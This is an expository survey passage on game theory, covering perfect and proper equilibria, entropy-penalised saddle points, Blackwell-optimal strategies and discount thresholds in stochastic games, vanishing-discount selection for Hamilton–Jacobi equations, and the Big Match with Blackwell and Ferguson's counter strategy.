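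Fiestras-Janeiro, Borm and van Megen (1996), in *Protective Behavior in Games*, arrive at the same strategies without referring to mistakes. Player 1 first maximises the worst payoff, then makes it occur against as few columns as possible, and then does the same for the next-worst payoff. In the game with rows T and B, every strategy's worst payoff is 0. T gives 0 against both columns, while any strategy that uses B gives 0 only against L. The next-worst payoff equals the probability of B, so player 1 maximises it by playing B for certain.

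### Perfect and proper equilibria

In 1975, Reinhard Selten used mistakes as a perturbation in games with any number of players. His paper *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* aimed to exclude unreasonable plans for positions that play does not reach, such as turning down the payoff of 1. In *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games*, Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) call a pair of strategies ε-perfect if every action has positive probability and every action that is not a best reply has probability at most ε. They define a perfect equilibrium as a limit of such pairs as ε tends to 0.

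Since R has positive probability in an ε-perfect pair, B earns more than T, so T can have probability at most ε. R is then a poor reply for player 2 and also has probability at most ε. The only perfect equilibrium is therefore (B, L). T is weakly dominated by B, meaning it never does better and sometimes does worse. As *Approximate truth of perfectness* points out, trembles turn weak dominance into strict dominance.

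Suppose that, with probability δ, player 2 trembles and plays a column drawn from a fixed distribution q instead of the intended one. This is equivalent to moving each payoff a fraction δ of the way towards its row's average under q. By Mills's theorem, any limit of player 1's optimal strategies as δ goes to 0 must earn the most against q among the optimal strategies of the original game. In the game with rows T and B, the trembles slightly raise B's payoff against an intended L.

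In the penny game the result depends on q. If Bob's slips favour heads, Alice should guess heads. If they favour neither side, Alice is indifferent, so each of her strategies is part of some perfect equilibrium. Roger Myerson therefore proposed in 1978 that players make serious mistakes much less often than minor ones. A pair of strategies is ε-proper if every action has positive probability and, whenever one action earns less than another, its probability is at most ε times that of the better action. A proper equilibrium is a limit of ε-proper pairs as ε tends to 0.

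Alice guesses heads and tails with equal probability in every ε-proper pair with ε below 1. Suppose instead that she guesses heads with probability above 1/2. Bob then does worse by hiding a penny heads up than tails up, so he hides it heads up at most ε times as often as tails up. That makes tails the better guess, so Alice must guess heads at most ε times as often as tails, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument rules out a probability below 1/2.

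Dresher's procedure led to the same mix, and it agrees with Myerson's definition in every matrix game. Miltersen and Sørensen credit van Damme with the proof that two players who both follow the procedure form a proper equilibrium. Fiestras-Janeiro and colleagues state that the proper equilibria of a matrix game are exactly the pairs of strategies that the procedure selects. They add that if it selects several strategies for a player, those strategies all earn the same payoff as each other against each of the opponent's pure strategies. One can therefore find a proper equilibrium by solving a finite sequence of linear programs instead of taking the limit in Myerson's definition.

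A game tree's matrix can be exponentially larger than the tree. For example, a player with d independent yes-or-no choices has 2^d complete plans, and the usual way to build a proper reply ranks all of them by payoff. Zhang and colleagues rank only the d choices. They assign probability δ to the mistake that lowers the payoff least, δ² to the next, and so on, and prove that some distribution over the 2^d plans has these probabilities and meets Myerson's condition if δ is small enough. They extend the idea to game trees in general, and for zero-sum games it leads to a polynomial-time algorithm.

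### Entropy penalties

One can also leave the players' hands steady and change their objectives. The entropy of a mixed strategy x is

H(x) = −Σ x_i ln x_i,

where a term with x_i = 0 counts as 0. Entropy is 0 for a pure strategy and reaches its maximum, ln m, when all m actions are equally likely. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) states the penalised game as one in which player 1 maximises, and player 2 minimises,

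F(x,y) = x·M·y + τH(x) − τH(y), with τ > 0.

Each player thus receives a bonus of τ times the entropy of their own strategy, or equivalently pays a penalty for being predictable.

The function F is continuous, strictly concave in x and strictly convex in y. By the minimax theorem for such functions, it has a saddle point, a pair from which neither player gains by deviating alone. There is only one. If (x,y) and (x',y') are both saddle points, then

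F(x,y) ≤ F(x,y') ≤ F(x',y') ≤ F(x',y) ≤ F(x,y),

because each step either moves player 2 away from a best reply or moves player 1 to one. All the terms are therefore equal, so x and x' both maximise F against y. A strictly concave function has only one maximiser, so x = x', and the same argument gives y = y'.

At the saddle point, player 1 plays row i with a probability proportional to exp(payoff of row i against y, divided by τ). Player 2's probabilities have the same form with the sign of the payoff reversed. Let b be the probability of B and r the probability of R in the game with rows T and B. Then

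b/(1−b) = exp(r/τ) and r/(1−r) = exp(−b/τ).

At τ = 0.1, b is about 0.514 and r is about 0.006. Since b is always above 1/2, r is less than exp(−1/(2τ)), which falls to 0 much faster than τ. So r/τ tends to 0 and b tends to 1/2. Player 2 sometimes plays R by mistake, but too rarely for the gain from B to outweigh player 1's preference for an even mix.

In general, the limit consists of the optimal strategies with the greatest entropy. To prove this, let (x_τ, y_τ) be the saddle point and (x*, y*) any pair of optimal strategies in M. Neither player gains by switching from the saddle point to the strategy in the optimal pair, so

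x*·M·y_τ + τH(x*) ≤ x_τ·M·y_τ + τH(x_τ),

x_τ·M·y_τ − τH(y_τ) ≤ x_τ·M·y* − τH(y*).

Add the two inequalities and cancel x_τ·M·y_τ. Since x* and y* are optimal in M, x*·M·y_τ is at least the value of M and x_τ·M·y* is at most the value. The payoff terms can therefore be dropped, and division by τ leaves

H(x*) + H(y*) ≤ H(x_τ) + H(y_τ).

Let τ tend to 0 along a sequence for which (x_τ, y_τ) converges to some pair (x, y). The bonuses disappear from the saddle-point inequalities in the limit, so x and y are optimal in M. Entropy is continuous, so H(x*) + H(y*) ≤ H(x) + H(y) for every optimal pair (x*, y*). Choosing y* = y shows that no optimal strategy of player 1 has more entropy than x, and choosing x* = x shows the same for player 2 and y. Each player's optimal set is convex and entropy is strictly concave, so each player has only one optimal strategy with maximum entropy. Every convergent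 sequence therefore has the same limit, and (x_τ, y_τ) converges as τ tends to 0.

For positive τ, x_τ need not be optimal in M, but the saddle-point inequalities imply that it secures at least the value of M minus τ ln(mn), where M has m rows and n columns.

Algorithms that learn to play zero-sum games can solve a penalised game and use the result as an approximate solution to the original. *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (2021) takes this approach for matrix games, and *Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) does so for stochastic games.

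Another penalty can have a different limit. van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, adds ε times the sum of the logarithms of a player's probabilities to that player's payoff, as a device for counting equilibria in games without ties of this kind. With rows T and B, player 2 then plays R with probability of about ε/b, which is of the same order as the penalty itself. Player 1's condition for a maximum becomes, in the limit,

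1/b = 1/(1−b) − 1/b,

so b = 2/3. The mistakes are now frequent enough to pull player 1 from the even mix towards B.

### Which limit is the right one?

If B's payoff against L falls from 0 to −ε, any strategy that uses B loses something against L, so T becomes player 1's only optimal strategy. The limiting probability of B is therefore 0 with this change, 1/2 with the entropy penalty, 2/3 with the logarithmic penalty and 1 with trembles. All four limiting strategies are optimal in the original game, so being a limit cannot single out one of them as correct.

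Small payoff changes alone can support any pure equilibrium. Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine (1987), in *On the Robustness of Equilibrium Refinements*, add a small bonus to every player's payoff at the equilibrium outcome, which makes each player's action the only best reply. In a matrix game, both players cannot receive a bonus at once, but slightly raising the other entries in the equilibrium row and slightly lowering the other entries in the equilibrium column has the same effect.

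Mixed strategies are different, because no small change to the four payoffs can make the even mix player 1's only optimal strategy. As long as B has a probability well above 0, R remains worse than L for player 2, so player 1 secures only the payoff against L. That payoff is linear in the probability of B, and a linear function cannot have its only maximum in the middle of an interval. To make the even mix the only optimal strategy, one can add it as a third row, (0, 1/2), and raise its first entry by ε. Fudenberg and colleagues use this construction for mixed equilibria in general, but agree with their referees that it is artificial.

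They conclude that an analyst who is unsure of the exact payoffs should hesitate to reject an equilibrium that is the limit of such strict equilibria in nearby games, provided that the nearby games reflect what the analyst is unsure about. Every pure equilibrium passes this test if players may have private information about one another's payoffs, but some fail if players' information concerns only their own payoffs and is independent of what the others know.

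Defenders of these methods can reply that each perturbation describes a different real imperfection, so we should expect different answers. Trembles describe slips in carrying out a plan, and the experiment in *Approximate truth of perfectness* built them into the rules by giving every choice a minimum probability. The payoff −ε describes an effort or fee that B requires. The entropy penalty fits players who, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) puts it, may not always choose the best response with certainty. *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* traces the same formulas to a 1995 model by Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey, in which random noise disturbs the payoffs. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991) instead justify perfect and proper equilibria by a theory of individual decisions, in which a player who regards R as infinitely less likely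 than L but still possible will choose B.

This reply is convincing when one knows the imperfection, but it makes the answer depend on the imperfection's details. According to van Damme, John Harsanyi argued that players always have a little private information about their own payoffs. Suppose player 1 privately sees a small random adjustment to each payoff. If the adjustments are small enough, player 2 still plays L, so player 1 plays B exactly when the adjustments favour B over T against L. The limiting probability of B is the probability of that event, which can be any number strictly between 0 and 1, depending on the distribution of the adjustments.

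Real players may also have several imperfections at once. If B loses ε against L and player 2 slips to R with probability δ, then B's expected payoff is δ − ε(1−δ) when player 2 intends L. Player 1 should choose B if δ is greater than ε(1−δ) and T if δ is smaller, however small δ and ε are. If the loss ε is instead combined with an entropy penalty of weight τ, and ε = cτ for a fixed c, the probability of B tends to 1/(1+e^c) as τ tends to 0, which is 1/2 for c = 0 and about 0.27 for c = 1.

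## Games where one player moves at a time, from 1962

Small mistakes and entropy penalties can select different strategies, but discounting gives a definite answer in games with perfect information. In these games, only one player has a choice in each state, and both players know the state. The matrix in Shapley's equation therefore has a single row or a single column at each state, so the player who moves can pick one best action instead of randomizing. For every λ, both players thus have optimal strategies that are stationary and pure, with one fixed action per state. A finite game has only finitely many pure stationary strategies.

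### Blackwell's theorem

Blackwell (1962), in *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, treated the undiscounted one-player problem as a limit of the discounted one and proved that the same pure stationary strategy is optimal for all sufficiently small discount rates λ. Such strategies are now called Blackwell optimal. Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025), in *Thresholds for Sensitive Optimality and Blackwell Optimality in Stochastic Games*, credit the extension to two-player games with perfect information to a 1969 paper by Thomas Liggett and Steven Lippman. Every such game has a λ0 > 0 such that any pair of pure stationary strategies optimal at one discount rate below λ0 is optimal at every discount rate below λ0.

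In a small example, player 1 first chooses between Take, which yields 1 now and 0 forever after, and Pass, which yields 0 now and gives the move to player 2. Player 2 then chooses between Rent, which means paying 1/4 at every stage from then on, and Buy, which means paying 2 once. At player 2's move, Rent costs 1/4 and Buy costs 2λ on the discounted scale.

| Discount rate | Player 1 | Player 2 | Value |
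|---|---|---|---|
| above 1/5 | Take | Rent | λ |
| between 1/8 and 1/5 | Pass | Rent | (1−λ)/4 |
| below 1/8 | Pass | Buy | 2λ(1−λ) |

The optimal strategies change at 1/5 and at 1/8, and then never again, so Pass and Buy are Blackwell optimal.

Gimbert and Zielonka (2010), in *Blackwell-Optimal Strategies in Priority Mean-Payoff Games*, write out the proof for two players. Fix a pure stationary strategy for each player. Let g be the list of payments in the various states and P the matrix of transition probabilities. The discounted payoffs x, one for each starting state, satisfy x = λg + (1−λ)Px, so

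x = λ(I − (1−λ)P)^(−1) g,

where I is the identity matrix. By Cramer's rule, every entry of x is a ratio of two polynomials in λ. There are finitely many strategies and states, so there are finitely many differences between such ratios, and, as with the conditions for a kernel, none of them changes sign below some λ0.

A pair of strategies is optimal among the pure stationary ones if it satisfies a finite list of inequalities between these payoffs. If the inequalities hold at one λ below λ0, they hold at every λ below λ0. More complicated deviations do not help either player, because a player facing a fixed stationary strategy has a one-player problem, which some pure stationary strategy solves.

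As λ tends to 0, the discounted payoff of each fixed pair of strategies tends to its long-run average, so the same inequalities hold for the averages. Blackwell optimal strategies are therefore also optimal for the average payoff, and v_λ tends to the average-payoff value. However, a strategy can be optimal for the average payoff without being Blackwell optimal. In the example, Take secures the average-payoff value of 0 but is not optimal for any λ below 1/5.

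The argument depends on the list being finite. In Renault's absorbing game, where the players move simultaneously, player 1's optimal probability 1/(1+√λ) differs for every discount rate λ, so no stationary strategy of player 1 is optimal at two rates.

Gimbert and Zielonka also allow each state its own discount rate w(s)t^π(s), where w(s) is a positive weight, π(s) is a positive whole number and t falls to 0. The payoffs are still ratios of polynomials, now in t, and the optimal strategies again stop changing. However, the limit payoff need not be the average payment. Suppose that play alternates between state X, with payment 1 and rate t, and state Y, with payment 0 and rate t². If we treat each rate as the chance that the game stops in that state, and the payoff as the payment in the last state, then for small t the game almost certainly stops at X. The payoff tends to 1, although the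 average payment is 1/2. In general, the limit payoff depends only on the states with the smallest exponent among those that play visits infinitely often. Parity games, a class from computer science in which the winner depends on whether that exponent is even or odd, are a special case.

### Average payoff, bias and later terms

The stream 1, 0, 1, 0, ... has the discounted payoff

λ(1 + (1−λ)² + (1−λ)⁴ + ...) = 1/(2−λ),

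and the stream 0, 1, 0, 1, ... has the payoff (1−λ)/(2−λ). Both tend to 1/2, but the first exceeds the second by λ/(2−λ). A player who can choose where to enter the cycle should start with the 1, however patient that player is.

Near λ = 0, one can expand the payoff of any pair of stationary strategies in powers of λ.

| Payments | Discounted payoff | Constant term | Coefficient of λ | Coefficient of λ² |
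|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, ... | 1/(2−λ) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1, ... | (1−λ)/(2−λ) | 1/2 | −1/4 | −1/8 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0, ... | λ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0, 0, ... | λ(1−λ) | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The constant term is the average payoff. The coefficient of λ is the bias, the total gain or loss from the starting state relative to receiving the average at every stage. For the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., the running total of the surplus over 1/2 is 1/2, 0, 1/2, 0, .... The mean of these totals, 1/4, is the bias. Two streams with the same average and bias can still differ in the next coefficient. The last two rows of the table each contain a single payment of 1, but it comes one stage later in the last row.

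In 1969 Arthur Veinott used such expansions to define a series of increasingly strict optimality criteria for one-player problems. For small λ, the first coefficient in which two expansions differ determines which payoff is larger, so the criteria compare coefficients lexicographically: average payoff first, then bias, then the coefficient of λ², and so on. A strategy is d-sensitive optimal if it is best in this order up to the coefficient of λ^(d+1). The case d = −1 compares only average payoffs, and d = 0 adds the bias. A strategy that is d-sensitive optimal for every d is Blackwell optimal. In the game with Take and Pass, if player 2 buys, player 1 obtains λ from Take and 2λ − 2λ² from Pass. Both averages are 0, but Pass is better because its bias is 2 and that of Take is 1.

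Veinott also proved that with n states one can stop at d = n − 2. Some games require all of these terms. Let a player choose between 0 forever and the payments 1, −3, 3, −1 followed by 0 forever. The second option has the payoff

λ(1 − 3(1−λ) + 3(1−λ)² − (1−λ)³) = λ(1 − (1−λ))³ = λ⁴.

It is better for every positive λ, but all its coefficients before that of λ⁴ are 0. This problem has five states, so the bound in Veinott's theorem is n − 2 = 3, and the comparison must go all the way to that bound.

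### How small λ must be

Sladký, in *On the Set of Optimal Controls for Markov Chains with Rewards*, calls Blackwell's existence proof nonconstructive because it shows that λ0 exists but not how large it is. The number of states alone cannot determine λ0. If a player can choose either 1 now and 0 afterwards, or 0 now and ε at every later stage, the payoffs are λ and (1−λ)ε. The second option is better only when λ/(1−λ) is below ε, and ε can be arbitrarily small. Recent work therefore assumes n states, integer payments between −W and W, and transition probabilities that are multiples of 1/M.

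Under these assumptions, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*, prove that all pure stationary strategies that are optimal at some λ below

1/(1 + 4W·M^(n−1)·b)

are Blackwell optimal. Here b is the largest binomial coefficient of n+1, which is 462 for n = 10.

Once the opponent's strategy is fixed, any stationary strategy that is not optimal can be improved by changing its action in just one state, so the proof only needs to compare strategies that differ in one state. The sign of each comparison is the sign of a polynomial in the interest rate r = λ/(1−λ) with integer coefficients. The polynomial has degree at most n − 1, and its coefficients are at most H = 2W·M^(n−1)·b in absolute value.

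It remains to show that such a polynomial has no positive root too close to 0 (root separation), and a classical bound of Cauchy is enough. The first nonzero coefficient is at least 1 in absolute value. After dividing by that term's power of r, the later terms add up to at most H(r + r² + ...) = Hr/(1−r) in absolute value, which is less than 1 when r is below 1/(2H). The later terms therefore cannot cancel the first, so no comparison changes sign between 0 and 1/(2H). Converting r back to λ gives the bound.

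Gaubert and colleagues had compared arbitrary pairs of strategies, which leads to polynomials of degree up to 2n − 1 and a factor M^(2n−1). For 10 states, payments of −1, 0 and 1, and probabilities that are multiples of 1/10, their bound requires λ to be below about 10^(−29). The newer bound is about 5 × 10^(−13).

How much room for improvement is left? Allamigeon and colleagues give a one-player problem that is in effect a lottery. The player can rest at 0 forever or buy tickets at a price of 2W − 1 each. A ticket wins if n − 1 draws in a row succeed, each with probability 1/M, and any failure sends the player back to the start. A winner receives 1 at every stage from then on. On average the player needs M^(n−1) tickets, at a total price of (2W−1)M^(n−1), while an income of 1 per stage is worth about 1/λ in the same units. Buying is therefore better only if λ is below roughly

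1/((2W−1)M^(n−1)).

Adding W − 1 to every payment puts them all between −W and W without changing any comparison. With the numbers above, this threshold is at most 10^(−9). The upper and lower bounds thus share the factor M^(n−1) and differ essentially by the binomial coefficient b, which grows roughly like 2^n.

Better polynomials will not close that gap, because Allamigeon and colleagues show that, for suitable M and W, the polynomial with the threshold as a root must have degree n − 1 and coefficients almost as large as their bound permits. Progress would require sharper information about the roots of these particular polynomials, or a method that does not use polynomials.

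If chance plays no part (M = 1), the lottery disappears and larger discount rates suffice. Strategies that are optimal at any λ below

1/(1 + 2Wn(n²−1)/3)

are optimal for the average payoff. For 100 states and payments of at most 10 in absolute value, this is about 1.5 × 10^(−7). Uri Zwick and Mike Paterson had found a bound of the same order in 1996. Each further coefficient that the strategies must also optimise multiplies the bound on 1/λ by less than n/4.

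In deterministic games, far fewer than n coefficients may suffice. Gaubert and colleagues prove that on the order of √(n(1 + ln W)) are enough, and the 2026 paper reaches the same order with smaller polynomials. This is because long cancellations, like that of the payments 1, −3, 3, −1 (the coefficients of (1−x)³), need a polynomial with a high-order zero at x = 1, and a theorem of Peter Borwein, Tamás Erdélyi and Géza Kós limits the order of that zero when the coefficients are small. In longer versions of the example, the payments grow exponentially with n.

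For payments of bounded size, it follows that ln(1/λ) need only be of order √n·ln n. Some deterministic problems require it to be at least of order (n ln n)^(1/3). In these problems, a player chooses between resting at 0 and going round a loop whose payments are the coefficients of a polynomial p. The loop is better exactly when p(1−λ) is positive, so a polynomial with a root very close to 1 produces a very small threshold for λ. Closing the gap between the two orders is an open problem.

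One of the two proofs of the √n·ln n bound in the 2025 paper used a printed version of a number-theoretic theorem that omitted a condition on the size of the polynomial. Allamigeon and colleagues restore the condition and recover a bound of the same order for deterministic games. In games with random transitions, the corrected bound is always weaker than the one from Cauchy's argument. Their paper also gives the first threshold bounds for d-sensitive optimality that hold for all perfect-information games with random moves. Earlier bounds applied only when every pair of stationary strategies eventually led to a single group of recurring states.

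### What is known about computation

With these thresholds, Blackwell-optimal strategies, which are also optimal for the average payoff, can be found by solving one discounted game with a sufficiently small λ. For one player, this takes polynomial time, because a linear program solves the discounted problem and the number of digits in λ grows only polynomially, even though λ itself is tiny.

No such algorithm is known for two players. A standard method is strategy iteration, which evaluates the current strategy, switches to better actions and repeats. The known bound on its number of rounds is roughly proportional to 1/λ, which is exponential in n when λ is set at the thresholds. The method can also run without a numerical λ, by comparing the coefficients lexicographically in every round. Gaubert and colleagues point out that an example Oliver Friedmann published in 2009 makes this version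 take exponential time even in deterministic games.

Deciding whether the value of a deterministic game is at least a given number is in NP ∩ coNP. An optimal pure stationary strategy of player 1 is a short proof that the value is at least that large, and one of player 2 is a short proof that it is not, since a computer can check either by solving a one-player problem. Few natural problems in this class have no known polynomial-time algorithm, but this is one of them. Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo still listed the existence of such an algorithm as a major open question in *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (October 2026).

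Hard deterministic games are provably fragile. If an adversary chooses the game and small independent random noise then changes every payment, variants of strategy iteration solve the resulting game in expected polynomial time, where the polynomial also depends on how concentrated the noise is. An earlier result covered only games with the same value at every state, and it bounded the running time with high probability but not on average. The newer proof is unlikely to extend to games with random transitions, because other researchers have found one-player problems of that kind in which strategy iteration takes more than polynomial time even after the noise is added.

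### Selecting a solution of the average-payoff equation

The bias also shows how a vanishing discount rate selects among the solutions of an equation. Suppose that the limit value is the same number c from every state, and that only player 1 has choices. Substituting v_λ(s) = c + λh(s) + ... into Shapley's equation, cancelling c and dividing by λ gives, as λ tends to 0,

c + h(s) = max over i of [g(s,i) + Σ q(s'|s,i) h(s')].

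In states that belong to player 2, the maximum becomes a minimum. This is the average-payoff equation, and its unknowns are the number c and the function h. Given any solution, if player 1 always picks a maximising action, the expected payment at each stage is at least c plus the current h minus the expected next h. Over n stages the values of h cancel except at the two ends, so player 1's expected total is at least nc minus the difference between the largest and smallest values of h. The expected average over n stages therefore falls short of c by at most that difference divided by n.

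If the limit value v0 varies between states, there are two equations. The first requires the players to preserve v0, and the second determines h using only actions that are optimal in the first, as in Mills's restricted game. Federgruen, in *On the functional equations in undiscounted and sensitive discounted stochastic games*, studies this pair of equations for general two-player stochastic games. Certain schemes of successive approximation converge to a solution whenever the players have stationary strategies in equilibrium for the average payoff.

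The equation determines c but not h. One can add a constant to h, and often there is more freedom than that. Consider a player who can stay in a state R, which pays 0, or go round a ring of states A, B, C with payments 3, 0 and −3. Moving between R and A costs 5 in either direction. The best average is c = 0, and the equation holds whenever

h(R) = β, h(A) = α + 2, h(B) = h(C) = α − 1,

with α − β anywhere between −7 and 3. The payments fix the differences within the ring, but the equation leaves the level of the ring relative to R open.

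Discounting determines both levels, α and β. Let w(s) = v_λ(s)/λ, the discounted total without the factor λ. At each state s on the ring, w(s) equals the current payment plus (1−λ) times w at the next state. Adding these three equations cancels the payments and leaves λ(w(A) + w(B) + w(C)) = 0. The sum w(A) + w(B) + w(C) is therefore 0 for every small λ, so α = 0 in the limit. The same argument at R gives β = 0.

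Now replace the linear discount by a cubic one, so that w(s) + λw(s)³ equals the best available payment plus the next w. Adding around the ring, one finds that the cubes must sum to 0. In the limit

(α+2)³ + 2(α−1)³ = 0,

or α³ + 6α + 2 = 0, which gives α ≈ −0.33, while β is still 0. Both limits solve the same average-payoff equation, but they can lead to different choices. Suppose that the player starts in another state and can enter R for free or A at a price of 1.8. Under the linear discount A is worth 2, so the player pays. Under the cubic discount A is worth about 1.67, so the player enters R.

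Mathematicians have developed this selection principle furthest in continuous time. A traveller on a closed surface, or its analogue in any dimension, chooses a velocity at every moment and pays a running cost that is convex in the velocity. The average-cost equation is then a Hamilton–Jacobi equation,

H(x, Du) = c0,

where x is the position, Du is the gradient of the unknown function u, and −c0 is the lowest possible average cost. The function H encodes the running cost and is convex in the gradient. Solutions may have kinks, so one works with viscosity solutions, a generalised kind that permits them. The discounted version is λu_λ + H(x, Du_λ) = c0, which has exactly one solution for each λ.

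Ni, Yan and Zavidovique (2026) recount the history in *Selection of Critical Solutions in Non-Monotone Vanishing Discount Problems*. Pierre-Louis Lions, George Papanicolaou and S. R. Srinivasa Varadhan introduced the discounted approximation and obtained solutions as limits along some sequences of λ. It was long unclear whether other sequences could lead to other solutions. In 2016 Andrea Davini, Albert Fathi, Renato Iturriaga and Maxime Zavidovique proved that if H is continuous, convex in the gradient and large for large gradients, then u_λ converges as λ tends to 0, so every sequence leads to the same solution. Without convexity, convergence may fail.

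Their theorem also identifies the limit as the largest subsolution whose average is at most 0 under every Mather measure. A subsolution is a function w with H(x, Dw) ≤ c0. A Mather measure describes how a traveller with the lowest average cost divides time among positions and velocities, so it corresponds to the ring.

Ni and Zavidovique (2026), in *Nonlinear Selection in Vanishing Discount Problems for Hamilton-Jacobi Equations*, give a short proof of convergence. Because u_λ and its slope are uniformly bounded, u_λ has a limit along some sequences of λ tending to 0, and each limit meets the averaging condition. Suppose another subsolution w also meets the condition but exceeds one of these limits by more than r > 0 at some point. They follow the optimal discounted path from that point for as long as w − u_λ stays above r. The discount term changes this difference only at a rate of order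 λ, so the path lasts longer and longer as λ falls, and its time averages approach a Mather measure. The average of u_λ along the path is at least 0 in the limit, so the average of w is at least r, which contradicts the condition on w. Every limit is therefore the largest admissible subsolution, which is unique.

The same paper answers a question of Jinxin Xue about the equation λu_λ³ + H(x, Du_λ) = c0. Its solutions also converge, but the limit is the largest subsolution for which the average of w³, not of w, is at most 0. In their example the optimal paths run along two circles on a torus. Every solution is constant on one circle and equals a constant minus

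f(x) = cos 2πx + ½ cos 4πx

on the other. The average of f is 0, so the linear discount makes both constants 0. The average of f³ is 3/8, and the cubic discount raises the second constant to about 0.196 while the first remains 0. The two selected solutions therefore differ by more than an overall constant.

Ni and Zavidovique prove convergence for every positive power of u, with the sign of u kept. Only the leading power matters, so a discount term u + u³ selects the same solution as u. Convergence fails in some examples with extremely flat discount terms, such as one that behaves like exp(−1/|u|) near 0.

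Changing the discount term can also steer the selection towards a chosen solution. Ni and colleagues multiply this term by a coefficient a(x) that is positive on one isolated part of the set of optimal paths and has a negative average under the Mather measures elsewhere. The largest solution of the discounted equation converges if the equation has suitable subsolutions, and adding a large enough multiple of λ to the right-hand side always ensures that they exist. When the chosen part is a single class of mutually connected optimal paths, the limit is, up to a constant, the least cost of reaching each point from that class, net of the average cost.

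## The Big Match: where the limit strategy fails, 1957 to 1974

In a game with perfect information, each player has a pure stationary strategy that is optimal at every sufficiently small discount rate. When players move simultaneously, a player's optimal strategy may keep changing as the discount rate falls, even if each player has only two actions and only one state is nonabsorbing. The standard example is the Big Match, from Dean Gillette's 1957 paper introducing stochastic games with a long-run average payoff.

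| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 1* | 0* |
| B | 0 | 1 |

*Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman, 2025) describes the Big Match as a guessing game. At every stage, player 1 tries to predict whether player 2 will choose L or R, playing T to predict L and B to predict R. Player 1 earns 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. After B, the game continues unchanged. The first time player 1 plays T, that stage's payoff repeats forever, so player 1 receives 1 at every later stage if player 2 chose L and 0 if player 2 chose R.

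### The discounted solution

Write v for the discounted value and p for the probability of T. The matrix in Shapley's equation has the row (1, 0) for T and the row ((1−λ)v, λ + (1−λ)v) for B. Player 1 therefore expects

p + (1−p)(1−λ)v against L, and (1−p)(λ + (1−λ)v) against R.

T is better against L and B is better against R, while player 2 prefers R against T and L against B. Both players must therefore randomise, and player 1 makes the two payoffs equal. The terms in v cancel, which leaves p = (1−p)λ, or

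p = λ/(1+λ).

With this p, the payoff against R is (λ + (1−λ)v)/(1+λ). Setting it equal to v gives 2λv = λ, so v_λ = 1/2 for every discount rate. Player 2 plays L and R with probability 1/2 each. T then gives player 1 an expected payoff of 1/2. B gives λ/2 from the current stage and (1−λ)/2 from the rest of the game, for the same total of 1/2.

The n-stage game also has value 1/2. *The Big Match with a clock and a bit of memory* (2018) gives an optimal rule for player 1, which is to play T with probability 1/(k+1) when k stages remain, including the current one. This is equivalent to choosing before the game, with equal probability, one of n+1 plans: play T at stage 1, or at stage 2, and so on up to stage n, or never.

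### A vanishing chance at each stage, an even chance overall

The probabilities λ/(1+λ) and 1/(n+1) both tend to 0, so the limit strategy is to play B at every stage. If player 2 always plays L, player 1 earns 0 with this strategy, the lowest payoff in the game, although the value is 1/2 for every λ.

Interpreting λ as the probability that the game stops after each stage explains the loss. The equation p = (1−p)λ means that, at each stage, player 1 is as likely to play T as to play B and then see the game stop. These two events are therefore equally likely to come first, so player 1 plays T before the game stops with probability 1/2. As λ falls, T becomes less likely at each stage, but the game lasts proportionally longer, about 1/λ stages on average, so this probability remains 1/2. Taking the limit one stage at a time makes it 0, because p tends to 0 at every stage.

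In Renault's absorbing game, player 1 could repair the limit strategy by playing the rare action with a small fixed probability. That repair fails here. Any fixed probability of T below 1 can be written as μ/(1+μ). If μ is greater than 0 and at most 1, this is the optimal probability at the discount rate μ; probabilities above 1/2 are not optimal at any rate. If the true rate is λ, the same comparison of chances gives player 1

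μ/(μ+λ) against constant L, and λ/(μ+λ) against constant R.

Against a fixed stationary strategy, player 2 faces a one-player problem in a single state, so player 2 can hold player 1 to the lower of these two payoffs but no lower. When μ = λ, both payoffs are 1/2. If player 1 chooses μ = 0.01 to match an expected discount rate of 0.01 but the true rate is 0.001, player 2 can hold the payoff to 1/11 by always playing R. For fixed μ, player 1's guarantee tends to 0 as λ does, so no stationary strategy guarantees a fixed positive amount at all small discount rates.

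Markov strategies, which let the probability of T depend on the stage number, do no better. Let p_t be the probability of playing T at stage t if the game is still open.

- If the sum of all the p_t is infinite, player 1 is certain to play T eventually. Player 2 plays R forever, and the game ends at 0.
- If the sum is finite, then for any ε > 0 there is a stage m after which the remaining p_t add up to less than ε. Player 2 plays R up to stage m and L from then on. Ending the game early yields 0, and player 1 plays T after stage m with probability less than ε. Otherwise every payment after stage m is 0, so the mean over n stages is at most ε + m/n.

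The same reply defeats every strategy of player 1 that ignores player 2's actions, because in this game such a strategy only determines the probability that T first occurs at each stage. A record of player 2's actions lets player 1 avoid a fixed timetable for T, so player 2 can no longer wait until the chance of T has run out. The past therefore matters, even though the remaining game is identical to the original one as long as player 1 has not played T. *The Big Match with a clock and a bit of memory* warns that reasoning only from this identity seems to show that every strategy is worthless. That reasoning mistakenly treats the past only as a sunk cost.

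### Blackwell and Ferguson's counter

David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson found such a strategy in 1968. In the version that Renault presents, player 1 keeps a counter k, which starts at some whole number M, rises by 1 whenever player 2 plays R and falls by 1 whenever player 2 plays L. At each stage player 1 plays T with probability

1/(k+1)².

Player 1 gets high payoffs during a run of R, and T becomes less likely. During a run of L, player 1 gets nothing, but T becomes more likely while it would catch player 2 playing L. If the counter reaches 0, player 1 plays T for certain. With M = 9, the long-run results against some simple replies are as follows.

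| Player 2's reply | Player 1's long-run average |
|---|---|
| L forever | 1 |
| R forever | 0.9 |
| R for 1,000 stages, then L forever | about 0.901 |
| R and L alternately | 0.45 |

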